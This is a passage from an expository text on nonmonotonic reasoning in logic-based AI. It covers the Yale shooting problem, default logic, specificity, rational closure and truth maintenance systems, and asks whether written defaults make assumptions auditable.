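loaded(T+1) ← loaded(T), not ~loaded(T+1)
alive(T+1) ← alive(T), not ~alive(T+1)
loaded(T+1) ← load(T)
~alive(T+1) ← shoot(T), loaded(T)
```

together with matching persistence rules for ~loaded and ~alive. Suppose Fred is alive at time 0, and someone loads the gun at time 0 and fires it at time 2. We derive loaded(1), and then loaded(2), because no rule gives us ~loaded(2). The last rule then gives ~alive(3), which prevents "alive" from persisting. This is the only stable model. We can't start by assuming that Fred survives and work back to an unloaded gun, because no rule leads in that direction.

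But the murder mystery requires us to reason backwards. If someone fires at time 0 and we add ~alive(2) as a fact, the program can't derive whether the gun was loaded. It therefore derives that Fred is alive at time 1 and dies during the wait, the same mistake as chronological minimization. To avoid this, we have to allow the gun to be either loaded or unloaded at time 0, and use Fred's death only to reject stable models in which he survives. In the models that remain, the gun was loaded.

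If we treat the missing car in this second way, we reject every stable model, because no rule ever removes the car. We could add rules that allow a theft at any time when the car is parked, which would give us a stable model for each possible time of the theft. But then, before Kautz looks out of the window, we can no longer conclude that his car is still there, since some stable models contain a theft. To restore this conclusion, we need to prefer models without thefts, which again means minimizing something.

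Whoever writes such a program can choose which facts persist. In the tutorial for CCalc, a program that answers questions about actions, the page *Example* declares "loaded" and "alive" to be "inertial" and explicitly rules out loading and shooting at the same time. It defines "wait" as neither loading nor shooting. This makes the assumption that nothing else happened easy to find in the program, but the assumption excludes only the listed actions. The page also shows how to check a conclusion by asking CCalc for a story in which Fred is still alive at the end. CCalc finds that there isn't one.

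### Is the problem solved?

Sandewall collected about a dozen such stories as a test for logics of action. In 1991 he found that most of the popular approaches failed on them, and that the situation was "only marginally different" from 1986. As Schubert describes it, Sandewall then stopped looking for one correct logic and treated the existing ones as tools, each suited to particular problems.

To work out which problems a tool is suited to, Sandewall first defined the right answers without using any nonmonotonic logic. He assumed that facts keep their values unless an action changes them, and that each action has a set of possible courses of change for each state in which it can begin. These assumptions determine a story's intended models, and one can then try to prove that a logic selects exactly those models for every story in some class. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a few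 successful examples, and it also shows when we can't rely on the method. The earlier failures suggest that we can't rely on a preference for late changes when we don't know an initial fact (whether the turkey was deaf) or when we learn something only afterwards (that the car had gone).

A correctness proof can't show whether the formal story is a good translation of the ordinary one. In another of Sandewall's stories, a motorcycle may or may not arrive in time for a ferry, and we are supposed to conclude that it ends up either at the landing or across the water. Schubert kept the form of the story but replaced the motorcycle with a hungry man arriving at a restaurant. If the man arrives too late to be seated at once, he needn't still be in the foyer ten minutes later, because he may have got a table or gone home. Our knowledge of how ferries and restaurants work isn't in the sentences of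 either story.

Schubert also considers adding the sentence, "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place." This is true of any story, so it adds no information in classical logic. Yet a listener will no longer be confident that the gun stayed loaded. Schubert concludes that the assumption came from the narrator, whom we expect to mention anything important. In a plan it comes from the planner, who intends not to unload the gun and can keep others away from it. We can reason from the assumption once somebody has written it down, but it seems to be a mistake to try to derive it from the logic itself.

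According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the frame problem "in its technical guise, is more-or-less solved". The original shooting story certainly is. In a 1998 debate with Murray Shanahan, Hayes said the story had never seemed to him to be a problem. Shanahan replied that we should distinguish the story from the difficulty it illustrates, which arises only in certain approaches to the frame problem. On that view, successor state axioms avoid the difficulty, and the other repairs remove it from approaches that had it. According to the encyclopedia, a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects, so a method that works for the shooting story may still need much more work.

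Solving the problem also doesn't give us a general reason to expect facts to persist. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A successor state axiom for fridgeons is easy to write. But if our vocabulary contained many such predicates, it would no longer be true that most actions leave most facts unchanged, and assuming persistence by default would be a bad policy.

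## What else goes wrong when defaults interact?

The Yale shooting problem arose in a theory about actions, but theories without actions can go wrong too, usually when someone adds another sensible default to a set that was working.

### Penguins as a default

When we stated "penguins don't fly" as a fact, no extension could contain the claim that a penguin flies. Suppose we write it as a default instead:

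> W = {penguin(opus), ∀x (penguin(x) → bird(x))}
>
> D = {bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x), penguin(x) : ¬flies(x) / ¬flies(x)}

Take two defaults, that birds fly and that penguins don't. Opus is a penguin and therefore a bird, so the prerequisites of both defaults hold. Applying either default blocks the other, so there is one extension in which Opus flies and another in which he doesn't. The Nixon example has the same pattern, but here every penguin is a bird, and we want the default about the narrower class to take priority. Reiter's definition doesn't give it priority.

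Early semantic networks, which stored knowledge as nodes joined by links, settled conflicts between defaults by following the shortest path. This gives the right answer for Opus the penguin, because the path through "penguins don't fly" is one link shorter than the path through "bird". But Reiter and Criscuolo found that the rule works only in the simplest cases. Suppose that Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically hawks, and no hawk is a pacifist. Someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican is then classed as a pacifist, only because whoever built the network happened to describe Quakers in one step and Republicans in two.

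*On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) gives a better test. It treats defaults as hypotheses that can explain a conclusion, and asks whether each explanation would still work if we knew less. If we knew only that Opus was a bird, we could still explain his flying by "birds fly", but we couldn't explain his not flying by "penguins don't fly". The reverse never happens, because anything that makes Opus a penguin also makes him a bird. (Poole excludes suppositions that already contain one of the conclusions.) We therefore prefer the explanation that uses "penguins don't fly", because it is more specific. For Nixon, each explanation works in some case where the other doesn't, so we prefer neither.

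For this test we have to imagine that Opus isn't a penguin while still assuming that penguins are birds. Reiter's W contains both kinds of fact without distinguishing them. Poole (1990), in *The Effect of Knowledge on Belief*, argues that we can't handle specificity without separating background knowledge, such as the fact that penguins are birds, from what we know about the particular case.

### One default leads to another

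University students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and university students typically aren't:

> student(x) : adult(x) / adult(x)
>
> adult(x) : employed(x) / employed(x)
>
> student(x) : ¬employed(x) / ¬employed(x)

If we know only that Fred is a student, he has no job in one extension. In another, we first conclude that he is an adult and then that he has a job. Reiter and Criscuolo remove the second extension as they did for Bill the dropout, by writing the exception into the general rule:

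> adult(x) : employed(x) ∧ ¬student(x) / employed(x)

This default is semi-normal, so we can no longer be sure that a theory containing it has an extension. They therefore looked for a way to write the exception with normal defaults, and found one for cases where members of the general class are typically not exceptions. Most adults aren't students, so we can write

> adult(x) : ¬student(x) / ¬student(x)
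>
> adult(x) ∧ ¬student(x) : employed(x) / employed(x)

If all we know about someone is that she is an adult, we assume that she isn't a student and then that she has a job. Neither default applies to Fred. The method is less natural in their example about age. All 21-year-olds are adults and adults are typically married, but we don't want to conclude that a 21-year-old is married. Hardly anyone would think of adding the default that adults typically aren't 21.

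With either method, we have to change a rule about adults because of something we know about students. If we later add a default about retired people, we have to change the rule about adults again. In classical logic, a set of true axioms stays true when we add another true one. Reiter and Criscuolo point out that default theories lack this property, because a new default can look correct by itself and still create unwanted conclusions.

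The usual database checks won't find an unwanted default conclusion, because it doesn't contradict anything. They catch entries that break a requirement, such as an age of 100 when every employee must be between 16 and 99. Reiter and Criscuolo therefore proposed a program that looks for defaults that might interact. For two defaults with opposite conclusions, the program would first try to prove that nothing can satisfy both prerequisites. If it failed, it would ask the designer what to conclude about something that satisfies both, and rewrite the defaults to match. The proposal is sensible, but someone still has to know the answer for each pair.

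*Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* by Delgrande and Schaub automates part of this work. Their method finds the smallest sets of rules that conflict and differ in specificity, and adds the exception to the more general rule. For penguins, it produces the default bird : flies ∧ ¬penguin / flies. It does not resolve conflicts like Nixon's.

Poole's test doesn't require any rewriting, but it can fail when we combine conclusions. To make concrete an example he gives using only letters, suppose Fred and Gina are both students, and their household has no wages if neither has a job and two wages if both do. The test correctly favours unemployment for each of them separately, but it doesn't favour "no wages" over "two wages". If we supposed only that Fred is a student and Gina is unemployed, we could explain "no wages" by the rule about students, but the rules about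 adults wouldn't explain either answer. If we supposed only that both are adults, we could explain only "two wages". The test gives no preference because each explanation works in a case where the other doesn't.

### An emu or an ostrich

Suppose that emus typically run, ostriches typically run, and we see a large bird that must be one or the other:

> W = {emu(b) ∨ ostrich(b)}
>
> D = {emu(x) : runs(x) / runs(x), ostrich(x) : runs(x) / runs(x)}

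We can't derive either prerequisite, so the only extension is Th(W), and we can't conclude that the bird runs. For the same reason, we couldn't conclude that Boris's hair was blond or black.

The special "or" of disjunctive default logic is one remedy. Each extension then contains either emu(b) or ostrich(b), and the bird runs in both. Another is to move the prerequisite into the conclusion, as Poole does with all his defaults:

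> true : emu(x) → runs(x) / emu(x) → runs(x)

If we do the same for ostriches, the extension contains both implications, and "runs" follows by ordinary reasoning. But implications also work backwards, so if we learn that a bird doesn't run, we can conclude that it isn't an emu, which we couldn't do with Reiter's version.

We may not always want to reason by cases, though. In *Conditioning on Disjunctive Knowledge*, Neufeld and Horton (1989) connect the question with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in separate groups disappears or reverses when we combine them. Suppose that in a drama society 20 members only act, 20 only sing, and 30 do both, and only those 30 come to rehearsals. Then most actors come (30 of 50), and so do most singers (30 of 50), but most members don't (only 30 of 70 do). Neufeld and Horton argue that we may therefore be right to draw a different conclusion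 from "A or B" than from either one alone, and that Reiter's logic can represent this while other approaches can't. This doesn't help with the bird, because nothing is both an emu and an ostrich. If most emus run and most ostriches run, so do most members of the two groups together.

### If every kind of bird is exceptional

Poole's way of writing defaults leads to a stranger problem. If birds typically fly and penguins don't, then from "Tweety is a bird" we conclude that she flies, and therefore that she isn't a penguin. This seems harmless until we make similar assumptions about every other kind of bird. Suppose there are only four kinds:

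> ∀x (bird(x) → penguin(x) ∨ hummingbird(x) ∨ sandpiper(x) ∨ canary(x))

Hummingbirds are unusual in their size, and sandpipers are unusual because they nest on the ground. If we assume that Tweety flies, is of ordinary size and nests in a tree, we rule out three kinds of bird, so she must be a canary. This is already a lot to conclude from knowing only that she is a bird.

Now we add that birds typically have dull colours, and that canaries are an exception. Tweety can't be ordinary in all four respects, because no kind of bird is. There are four extensions, and she is exceptional in a different respect in each. In one of them she is a penguin and doesn't fly. Adding these statements about colour therefore prevents a skeptical reasoner from concluding that Tweety flies.

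Poole came across this problem while using his own default reasoning program, Theorist. He compared it with the *lottery paradox*. In a large lottery it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it won't win, but these beliefs together contradict the fact that one of them will. He proved that no system can meet all of the following requirements:

| Requirement | Systems that give it up |
|---|---|
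| If "birds fly" is a default and we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that she flies. | circumscription, and systems that accept only what is in every extension |
| If we conclude a and we conclude b, we conclude "a and b". | systems that accept what is in at least one extension, and many that use probabilities |
| We can state facts containing "or", and any defaults that don't directly conflict. | inheritance networks |
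| We never conclude anything we know to be false. | none that Poole knew of |

The third requirement lets us state the fact that every bird is exceptional in at least one of n respects, together with n defaults, one for each respect, that birds are ordinary in that respect. The first requirement then lets us conclude that Tweety is ordinary in each respect, and the second, that she is ordinary in all of them. This contradicts the fact that every bird is exceptional in at least one.

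Reiter's semi-normal defaults do not reliably avoid the difficulty. With bird : flies ∧ ¬penguin / flies, and similar defaults for the other properties, we conclude that Tweety is ordinary in all four respects, as long as we don't also state that penguins don't fly, hummingbirds are small, and so on. The same reasoning led us to conclude that both of Matt's arms were usable when we knew that one was broken. Poole notes that the two examples have almost the same structure, although we want different answers. A purely formal repair for one is therefore likely to fail on the other. Doerpmund (1997), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, argues that Pollock's theory of defeasible reasoning fails on the lottery paradox for the same reason.

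### Drowning and floating

An exception in one respect may also block unrelated conclusions, which is called the *drowning problem*. Birds typically fly and have wings. Penguins don't fly but do have wings, so we want to conclude that a penguin has wings without concluding that it flies. Reiter's defaults allow this because each default has its own consistency check. With a single abnormality predicate for birds, we can no longer conclude that penguins have wings, just as we lost the conclusion about feathers in circumscription.

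The right answer depends on how the properties are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Koons suggests looking at causes. Strong forelimb muscles are causally related to flying, so we shouldn't assume that a bird that can't fly has them. Separate defaults for flying and for muscles don't contain this information, so we would have to add it.

The opposite problem is the *floating conclusion*, which a reasoner may accept even though every argument for it is in doubt. Suppose we extend the Nixon example so that Quakers are typically doves, Republicans are typically hawks, nobody is both, and both doves and hawks are typically politically active. Nixon is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, but he is politically active in both. A skeptical reasoner therefore accepts that he is politically active without accepting either reason for it.

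The conclusion that he is politically active follows either way, but a conclusion supported like this can still be wrong. Suppose one witness says that a driver took the bridge past the bank, and another says that he took the tunnel, which also comes out by the bank. At least one of them is wrong about the route, which is a reason to trust both of them less, and the driver may have taken a third road that doesn't pass the bank. John Horty thinks we should accept floating conclusions only when a mistake would do little harm and having a conclusion is valuable. To avoid them, we can require a single argument that is acceptable in every extension, instead of a possibly different argument in each.

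### Three laws

Instead of collecting more examples, we can ask what general laws default inference should obey. Cautious Monotony and Rational Monotony came up at the start, and logicians usually add a third law, Cut. For a sentence p and a set of premises A, the three laws are:

Under **Cut**, if A supports p, and A together with p supports q, then A supports q. Under **Cautious Monotony**, if A supports both p and q, then A together with p supports q. Under **Rational Monotony**, if A supports q and doesn't support ¬p, then A together with p supports q.

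Together, the first two mean that adding a conclusion to the premises doesn't change what we can conclude. We can therefore store a conclusion and use it later without deriving it again.

These laws can fail if "supports" only means "makes more likely than not". Suppose that three quarters of vegans are environmentalists, two thirds of vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, and no other vegans do. Then only half of all vegans avoid palm oil, which violates Cut.

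Skeptical default logic obeys Cut. If p is in every extension of a theory and we add it to the facts, each old extension is still an extension, because we could already derive p in it. So anything in all the new extensions is also in all the old ones.

But skeptical default logic doesn't obey Cautious Monotony. David Makinson showed this with two normal defaults and no facts:

> true : p / p
>
> p ∨ q : ¬p / ¬p

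At first we can apply only the first default, because the second requires "p or q", which we haven't derived. Applying the first gives us p, and "p or q" follows, but the second default is now blocked because ¬p contradicts p. No other extension is possible, because one containing ¬p would need the second default, and we can't derive "p or q" without p. The skeptical conclusions are therefore exactly the consequences of p, including "p or q".

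Suppose we add "p or q", which a skeptical reasoner already believes, to the facts. We can then apply the second default first, which gives us ¬p and blocks the first default. This creates a second extension, without p, so the skeptical reasoner no longer concludes p.

One could object that nobody would write these two defaults together. If p normally holds, then "p or q" normally holds because p does, so it makes little sense to add that p is normally false when "p or q" is true. But the same thing happens with reasonable defaults. Suppose that all students are adults, members of the students' union are typically students, and adults typically aren't students:

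> member(x) : student(x) / student(x)
>
> adult(x) : ¬student(x) / ¬student(x)

If we know only that Fred is a member, we conclude that he is a student and therefore an adult. If we then confirm that he is an adult, we can apply the second default first, and a skeptical reasoner stops believing that he is a student. Reiter and Criscuolo used the second default to keep their theory normal.

### Keeping the reasons

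Gerhard Brewka's *cumulative default logic*, which he proposed in 1991, stores each belief together with the assumptions behind it. Instead of just "Fred is an adult", we store

> ⟨adult(fred), {student(fred)}⟩

which means that we believe Fred is an adult on the assumption that he is a student. We may apply a default only if its justification and conclusion are consistent with all our beliefs and all the stored assumptions taken together. Adding this pair to the facts changes nothing, because the default that adults typically aren't students contradicts the stored assumption.

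But if we see Fred's birth certificate, we have to add "Fred is an adult" with no assumptions attached, and the second extension comes back. Brewka's version therefore helps when we store our own conclusions, but not when we confirm them independently. I find the second case more troubling, because evidence that agrees with everything we believed shouldn't make us less certain that Fred is a student.

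Like constrained default logic, cumulative default logic checks all the assumptions together, so it handles Matt's arms correctly but not the traveller's packing. It also separates the two reasons for thinking that Nixon is politically active. One extension pairs this belief with the assumption that he is a dove, and the other pairs it with the assumption that he is a hawk, so the two extensions have no pair in common that contains the belief.

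### Preferential systems

In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor started from the laws. We will write a ⇝ b for "if a, then normally b". They asked which statements of this form follow from others, and gave these rules:

> a ⇝ a.
>
> If a and b are logically equivalent and a ⇝ c, then b ⇝ c.
>
> If a ⇝ b and b logically implies c, then a ⇝ c.
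>
> If a ⇝ b and a ∧ b ⇝ c, then a ⇝ c. (Cut)
>
> If a ⇝ b and a ⇝ c, then a ∧ b ⇝ c. (Cautious Monotony)
>
> If a ⇝ c and b ⇝ c, then a ∨ b ⇝ c. (Or)

We can interpret the rules by ordering possible states of the world by how normal they are. Then a ⇝ b means that b is true in all the most normal states where a is true. It has been proved that the relations that obey the rules are exactly those that come from such orderings.

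This fixes several of the problems above. By the rule Or, a bird that is an emu or an ostrich normally runs. Penguins are birds and normally don't fly, so by Cautious Monotony something that is both a penguin and a bird normally doesn't fly. Similarly, a union member who is an adult is normally a student.

We can also derive that birds normally aren't penguins. In the most normal states in which Tweety is a bird, she flies. If she were a penguin in one of those states, that state would also be among the most normal ones in which she is a penguin, since penguins are birds, and so she wouldn't fly in it.

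By the same reasoning, if all four kinds of bird are exceptional, birds normally aren't penguins, hummingbirds, sandpipers or canaries. But every bird is one of these, so there can be no most normal state in which Tweety is a bird, and therefore no such state at all. Instead of producing four extensions, the defaults contradict the existence of birds. Poole noticed this in one of Judea Pearl's probabilistic systems, where a default means that exceptions are almost infinitely rare, so a few exceptional kinds can't add up to all the birds. He concluded that such a system isn't suitable for "birds fly", because flightless birds aren't that rare.

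The main new fault is that we can derive too little. From "birds normally fly" we can't derive that green birds normally fly, because in some orderings the most normal green birds don't fly. Delgrande and Schaub call systems like this too weak, since we must also assume that properties are irrelevant unless known to matter.

### Rational closure

Rational Monotony would let us conclude that green birds normally fly if birds normally fly and aren't normally non-green. But we can't just add it as another rule, because it applies only when "birds are normally non-green" does *not* follow from our defaults. We can extend a set of defaults in many ways so that it obeys Rational Monotony, but the conclusions shared by all these extensions are only those we could derive without it.

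In 1992 Lehmann and Magidor proposed choosing one of them, the *rational closure*, by treating everything as no more exceptional than it has to be. Take these defaults:

> bird ⇝ flies
>
> bird ⇝ wings
>
> penguin ⇝ bird
>
> penguin ⇝ ¬flies

We read each of the four defaults as an ordinary implication. A sentence has rank 0 if it is consistent with all four. "Bird" has rank 0, but "penguin" doesn't, because together with the implications it gives both "flies" and "not flies". We then remove the defaults whose conditions have rank 0, which are the two about birds. "Penguin" is consistent with the remaining two, so it has rank 1. We find higher ranks the same way, and conclude a ⇝ b if "a and b" has a lower rank than "a and not b".

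| Question | Rank if it does | Rank if it doesn't | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a green bird fly? | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Does a penguin fly? | 2 | 1 | no |
| Does a penguin have wings? | 1 | 1 | none |

We can now conclude that green birds fly, and still that penguins don't. But we can no longer conclude that penguins have wings, because we removed both defaults about birds when only one of them caused the conflict. Rational closure therefore has the drowning problem. It also concludes that Bill, a dropout, is employed, since no default conflicts with the chain from "dropout" to "adult" to "employed".

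Rational Monotony may be wrong in some cases. In Stalnaker's counterexample, we believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. We then learn that Verdi and Bizet came from the same country. We no longer know which country that was, but we still believe that Satie is French. Verdi may have been French, so we can't rule out that he and Satie came from the same country. If we now learn that they did, Rational Monotony requires us to keep believing that Satie is French. Stalnaker thinks we should suspend judgment, because all three might be Italian.

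One could answer that we would have to give up two of our original beliefs if all three were Italian, but only one if all three were French. Lehmann's later *lexicographic closure* counts in this way. *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* presents it as an alternative to Reiter's logic. It keeps violations to a minimum, first among the most specific defaults and then among the more general ones. A penguin with wings violates only "birds fly", while a penguin without wings also violates "birds have wings", so we conclude that penguins have wings.

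The drawback of counting violated defaults is that the answer depends on how we write them. Suppose we expect Anne, Phil and Frank at a party, and then learn that either Frank isn't coming or both Anne and Phil aren't. With one default per person, we conclude that only Frank will stay away, because this violates one default instead of two. If we had written "Anne and Phil come" as a single default, each possibility would violate one default, and we couldn't tell which to expect.

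### Is the logic at fault?

Some of these results may be correct for one meaning of "default" and wrong for another. Lehmann distinguishes two readings of a default such as "birds fly". On the *prototypical* reading, it describes typical birds. On the *presumptive* reading, we presume that a bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary. Suppose we have two defaults, that the lift works and that the escalator works, and we learn that at least one of them is out of order. On the prototypical reading, this isn't a typical day, so we can't conclude anything from either default. On the presumptive reading, we still presume as much as we can, and conclude that exactly one of them works.

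Lehmann considers rational closure the correct account of the prototypical reading. If so, drowning isn't a fault on that reading, because a penguin isn't a typical bird and we can't infer that it has wings from statements about typical birds. He thinks default logic was meant to capture the presumptive reading, on which failing to conclude that a penguin has wings would be a mistake. This answer seems right to me, but authors have to say which reading they intend, because "birds fly" is worded the same way on both.

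Poole considers another defence, which applies when defaults express a convention, as in McCarthy's example of the bird cage. If I must tell you when a bird doesn't fly, then two extensions show that I have broken the convention, because Tweety is exceptional in at least one respect and I should have told you which. On this view the lottery problem can't arise in a correct knowledge base, and we should repair the knowledge base instead of the logic. Poole describes how a program could look for multiple extensions in the background and ask the user to cancel one of the defaults.

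The convention works only if the author knows what the exception is. An author who can't remember which of Matt's arms was broken can't state the exception. Poole's example of the presumption of innocence has the same difficulty. We presume that each person is innocent, but we know that somebody is guilty of a crime. If we minimize guilt, the guilty person could be anyone, so we can't conclude that Judge Jones is innocent. We can conclude only that Judge Jones and Jack the Ripper aren't both guilty. A court can't name the exception before the trial, but it still has to presume that each defendant is innocent. To do so consistently, it has to give up the second of Poole's requirements and presume that each person is innocent without presuming that everyone is.

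## Does writing defaults down make assumptions auditable?

An anomaly such as the lottery problem is easier to repair if we can tell which assumptions produced it. We will call a theory's assumptions *auditable* to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. Can a reader find every assumption?
2. Can she trace which assumptions a given conclusion used?
3. Can she tell what information would defeat the conclusion?
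4. Can she foresee what the assumptions jointly imply?

A theory can pass some of these and fail others. Brewka and colleagues give the example of Professor Jones, who normally has an espresso in the campus café after lunch. At about one o'clock someone who needs to talk to her walks over there, and meets a crowd leaving the building because of a fire alarm. He was relying on something like the default

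> afterLunch : inCafe / inCafe

The assumption is easy to find, because it comes after the colon. If a program had told him to go to the café, he could trace its advice to this default and the time of day. It is harder to tell what would defeat the conclusion. The default doesn't mention fire alarms, for example, and an alarm defeats the conclusion only if the theory also implies that people leave a building when the alarm sounds. He would therefore have to look for anything that could imply ¬inCafe. To foresee how the defaults interact, he would also have to consider the others about Jones, such as one that she stays in her office on deadline days.

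The main formalisms differ less in whether they pass these tests than in where they fail:

| | Find the assumptions? | Trace a conclusion? | Tell what would defeat it? | Foresee joint effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | Only if we know the policy, since none of the recorded facts mentions it | Yes. Each added negation rests on our failure to derive one atom | Yes, for a single negation: anything that lets us derive the atom | Yes for Horn theories, but "p or q" can lead to a contradiction |
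| Logic programs with stable models | Mostly. "Not" marks each use of missing information, but nothing marks a predicate as complete | Yes for atoms in the model, with more work for missing ones | Partly. A new rule anywhere may supply a missing atom | Often not. One rule can remove every stable model |
| Default logic | Mostly, but a justification may mean "this is so" or only "this may be so" | Yes, within one extension | Partly. A new fact can block a default, or create an extension without the conclusion | Often not. Extensions can multiply or disappear |
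| Circumscription | Partly. The axioms contain ab, but not the policy | Partly. We can list the cases assumed normal, but each rests on a comparison of whole models | Often not. Even "penguins exist" can defeat a conclusion about Tweety | Often not, as the shooting example showed |
| Autoepistemic logic | Mostly, but usually no premise states that the premises are all the agent knows | Yes, within one stable expansion | Partly, as in default logic | Often not. A belief may support itself |

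### Programs that keep their reasons

Tracing is the easiest of the four to automate. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records another program's inferences. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarizes how it works. The system has a node for each statement, marked "in" if the other program accepts the statement and "out" if it doesn't. The system records each inference as a *justification* with an in-list and an out-list of nodes. A justification supports its conclusion as long as every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out.

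A justification for "Tweety flies" might have "bird" on its in-list and "penguin" on its out-list. This is equivalent to the rule flies ← bird, not penguin. The system doesn't accept circular support, so if no contradiction arises, the nodes marked "in" form a stable model of the corresponding logic program.

Suppose we push Tweety off a branch and she drops to the ground, which contradicts the belief that she flies. The system traces the contradiction back through its justifications to the assumptions behind it and selects one to give up. It can give up "Tweety flies" only if it believes something on the out-list, so it adds a justification for "penguin". This removes the contradiction, but the system now believes that Tweety is a penguin only because nobody listed any other exception. She may have a broken wing instead. Someone who traces the new belief will find the justification the system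 added to remove the contradiction, but no evidence that Tweety is a penguin.

De Kleer mainly objected that such a system considers only one set of beliefs at a time. It can't easily compare two solutions that rest on contradictory assumptions, which he needed to do in his work on electronic circuits. The system also counts a statement as an assumption only while the justification currently supporting it has something on its out-list. If the system switches to another justification, the statement may no longer count as an assumption, although the reasoner still believes it. The assumptions an auditor finds behind a conclusion therefore depend on which justification the system is using at the time.

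### Labels and recorded contradictions

De Kleer's assumption-based system attaches a *label* to each statement. The label lists the sets of assumptions from which the statement follows, and the system keeps it up to date so that it has four properties:

- No set in the label contains a known contradiction.
- The statement follows from each set.
- Every consistent set from which the statement follows contains one of the sets in the label.
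- No set in the label contains another.

A statement follows from a set of assumptions if we can derive it from them using the inferences recorded so far. When the system finds that some assumptions contradict one another, it records that set and removes it, and any larger set that contains it, from every label.

In one of de Kleer's examples, assumption A gives x = 1, B gives y = −x, and C gives z = x. The system has already recorded that A and B contradict each other. It is then given z = 1, which depends on no assumption.

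| Statement | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | {A} | {A}, {C} |
| y = −x | {B} | {B} |
| z = x | {C} | {C} |
| z = 1 | {A, C} | { } |
| y = −1 | no sets | {B, C} |

We find a conclusion's label by taking one set from the label of each statement used to derive it and combining those sets. At first, we could get y = −1 only by combining {A} with {B}. A and B contradict each other, so the label of y = −1 contained no sets. We could get z = 1 by combining {A} with {C}.

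Once we know that z = 1 whatever we assume, its label becomes the empty set of assumptions, and we remove {A, C} because it is a superset of the empty set. We can also derive x = 1 from z = 1 and z = x, assuming only C. Combining {C} with {B} then gives y = −1 under {B, C}.

The labels make conclusions easy to trace, since we can read off that y = −1 depends on B and C. They also help us see what would defeat a conclusion. We lose y = −1 if we reject B, but we keep x = 1 if we reject only A, because C supports it independently. To withdraw x = 1, we would have to reject both A and C.

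De Kleer used the same idea to find faults in circuits. Each assumption is that a particular component works, and the label on a prediction lists the components it depends on. If a measurement contradicts the prediction, at least one of those components is faulty.

Labels can also reveal a floating conclusion. Nixon is politically active if he is a typical Quaker (Q) and doves are typically active (D), or if he is a typical Republican (R) and hawks are typically active (H). The label of "active" is therefore {Q, D}, {R, H}. The system has also recorded that Q and R contradict each other, so a reader can see that at least one of the conclusion's two supports is wrong.

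None of this helps with undeclared assumptions. If a programmer enters "the sensor is accurate" as a plain fact, its label is the empty set, like the label of z = 1, so no conclusion drawn from it will appear to depend on the sensor. De Kleer acknowledges that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult, and in his system the designer makes that decision.

Labels can also become too long to read. Provan (1988), in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, treats finding these minimal supports as one of the two problems that such a system solves. Suppose a bridge is safe if all ten of its cables are sound, and a different pair of inspectors has passed each cable. There are twenty assumptions, one for each inspector's reliability. We can rely on either inspector for each cable, so the label for "the bridge is safe" contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of ten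 assumptions. The recorded inferences are much shorter, with only ten pairs of inspectors and one rule about the bridge. De Kleer found that his system could handle as many as a thousand assumptions in practice, mainly because contradictions usually involve only a few assumptions and so rule out many sets at once. That doesn't help here, because the inspectors don't contradict one another.

### Explaining what is missing

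We can explain an answer set in a similar way, by showing which rules support each atom. The difficulty comes from conditions that contain "not". Here is a small program for deciding whether a passenger may board a flight:

```
board ← ticket, not barred
barred ← reported, not cleared
barred ← unpaid
ticket
reported
cleared
```

Its only stable model contains the three facts and "board". To explain "ticket", we point to the fact. To explain "board", we point to the first rule, but we also have to explain why "barred" is missing, which means checking every rule that could have produced it. The passenger has been reported, but she has also been cleared, so the rule about reports doesn't apply. The other rule doesn't apply because it requires "unpaid", which no fact or rule in the program produces.

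One successful derivation is enough to explain why an atom is in the model, but to explain why an atom is missing, we have to show why every possible derivation fails. If 500 airports have direct flights to Oslo, we can explain why a traveller can reach Oslo by giving a single route, but to explain why she can't, we have to show that she can't reach any of the 500. To explain a missing atom, we also have to assume that we have the whole program. If someone adds a seventh line, barred ← expired_passport, the explanation of "ticket" is unaffected, but the explanation of "board" now has a gap.

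The explanation of a missing atom may also be circular. In the earlier program, where the only flights to Oslo and Bergen are between the two, a traveller can't reach Oslo because she can't reach Bergen, and vice versa. This explanation works if we consider both cities together. Every rule that could get her to either city requires her to be in one of them already, so she can reach neither.

In other cases the explanation is circular and goes no further. In the airport program, flight AC203 is at gate 1 because it isn't at gate 2, and it isn't at gate 2 because it is at gate 1. Another stable model has the flight at gate 2, with an equally good explanation. An accurate explanation would have to mark this step as a choice.

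A derivation may even leave out the real reason. In the logic program for the murder mystery, we used Fred's death only to reject stable models in which he survives. In the models that remain, the only reason given for the gun being loaded is that it wasn't unloaded, and his death doesn't appear in the derivation. To find the reason we wanted, we have to assume that the gun was unloaded, follow the consequences, and see that Fred would have survived. This is closer to how a detective would argue, but it requires us to explain a model we rejected.

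### What the written theory leaves out

Even a complete record of the rules used omits some of what a conclusion depends on, most basically the choice of vocabulary. Our rule for the railway crossing treats seeing no train as evidence that there is none if the driver has a clear view. If the program has no predicate for a driver who is looking the wrong way, none of its rules can make an exception for him, and no explanation will mention him.

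Two names for the same thing cause a related problem. De Kleer calls it crucial that statements with the same meaning share a node, because his system doesn't interpret their content. If one clerk records that a flight is "late" and another that it is "delayed", a contradiction involving the first statement won't affect conclusions drawn from the second.

It may also be unclear which predicates the author regards as complete. The boarding program relies on containing every unpaid bill, but that assumption appears nowhere in the code. If a clerk misspells "unpaid" as "unpayed", the program finds no "unpaid" fact and lets the passenger board. Strong negation lets the author write this assumption as a separate rule for each predicate, but does not require it.

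With circumscription, a reader also needs the policy. Default logic has no such policy, but it does have variants. Delgrande and Schaub compare four of them on two small theories. One theory has the same form as the traveller's defaults about packing a sweater and a swimsuit. To make the other concrete, suppose that we cross the river today if the ferry may be running, and book a hotel if we may not be crossing:

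> true : ferry / cross
>
> true : ¬cross / hotel

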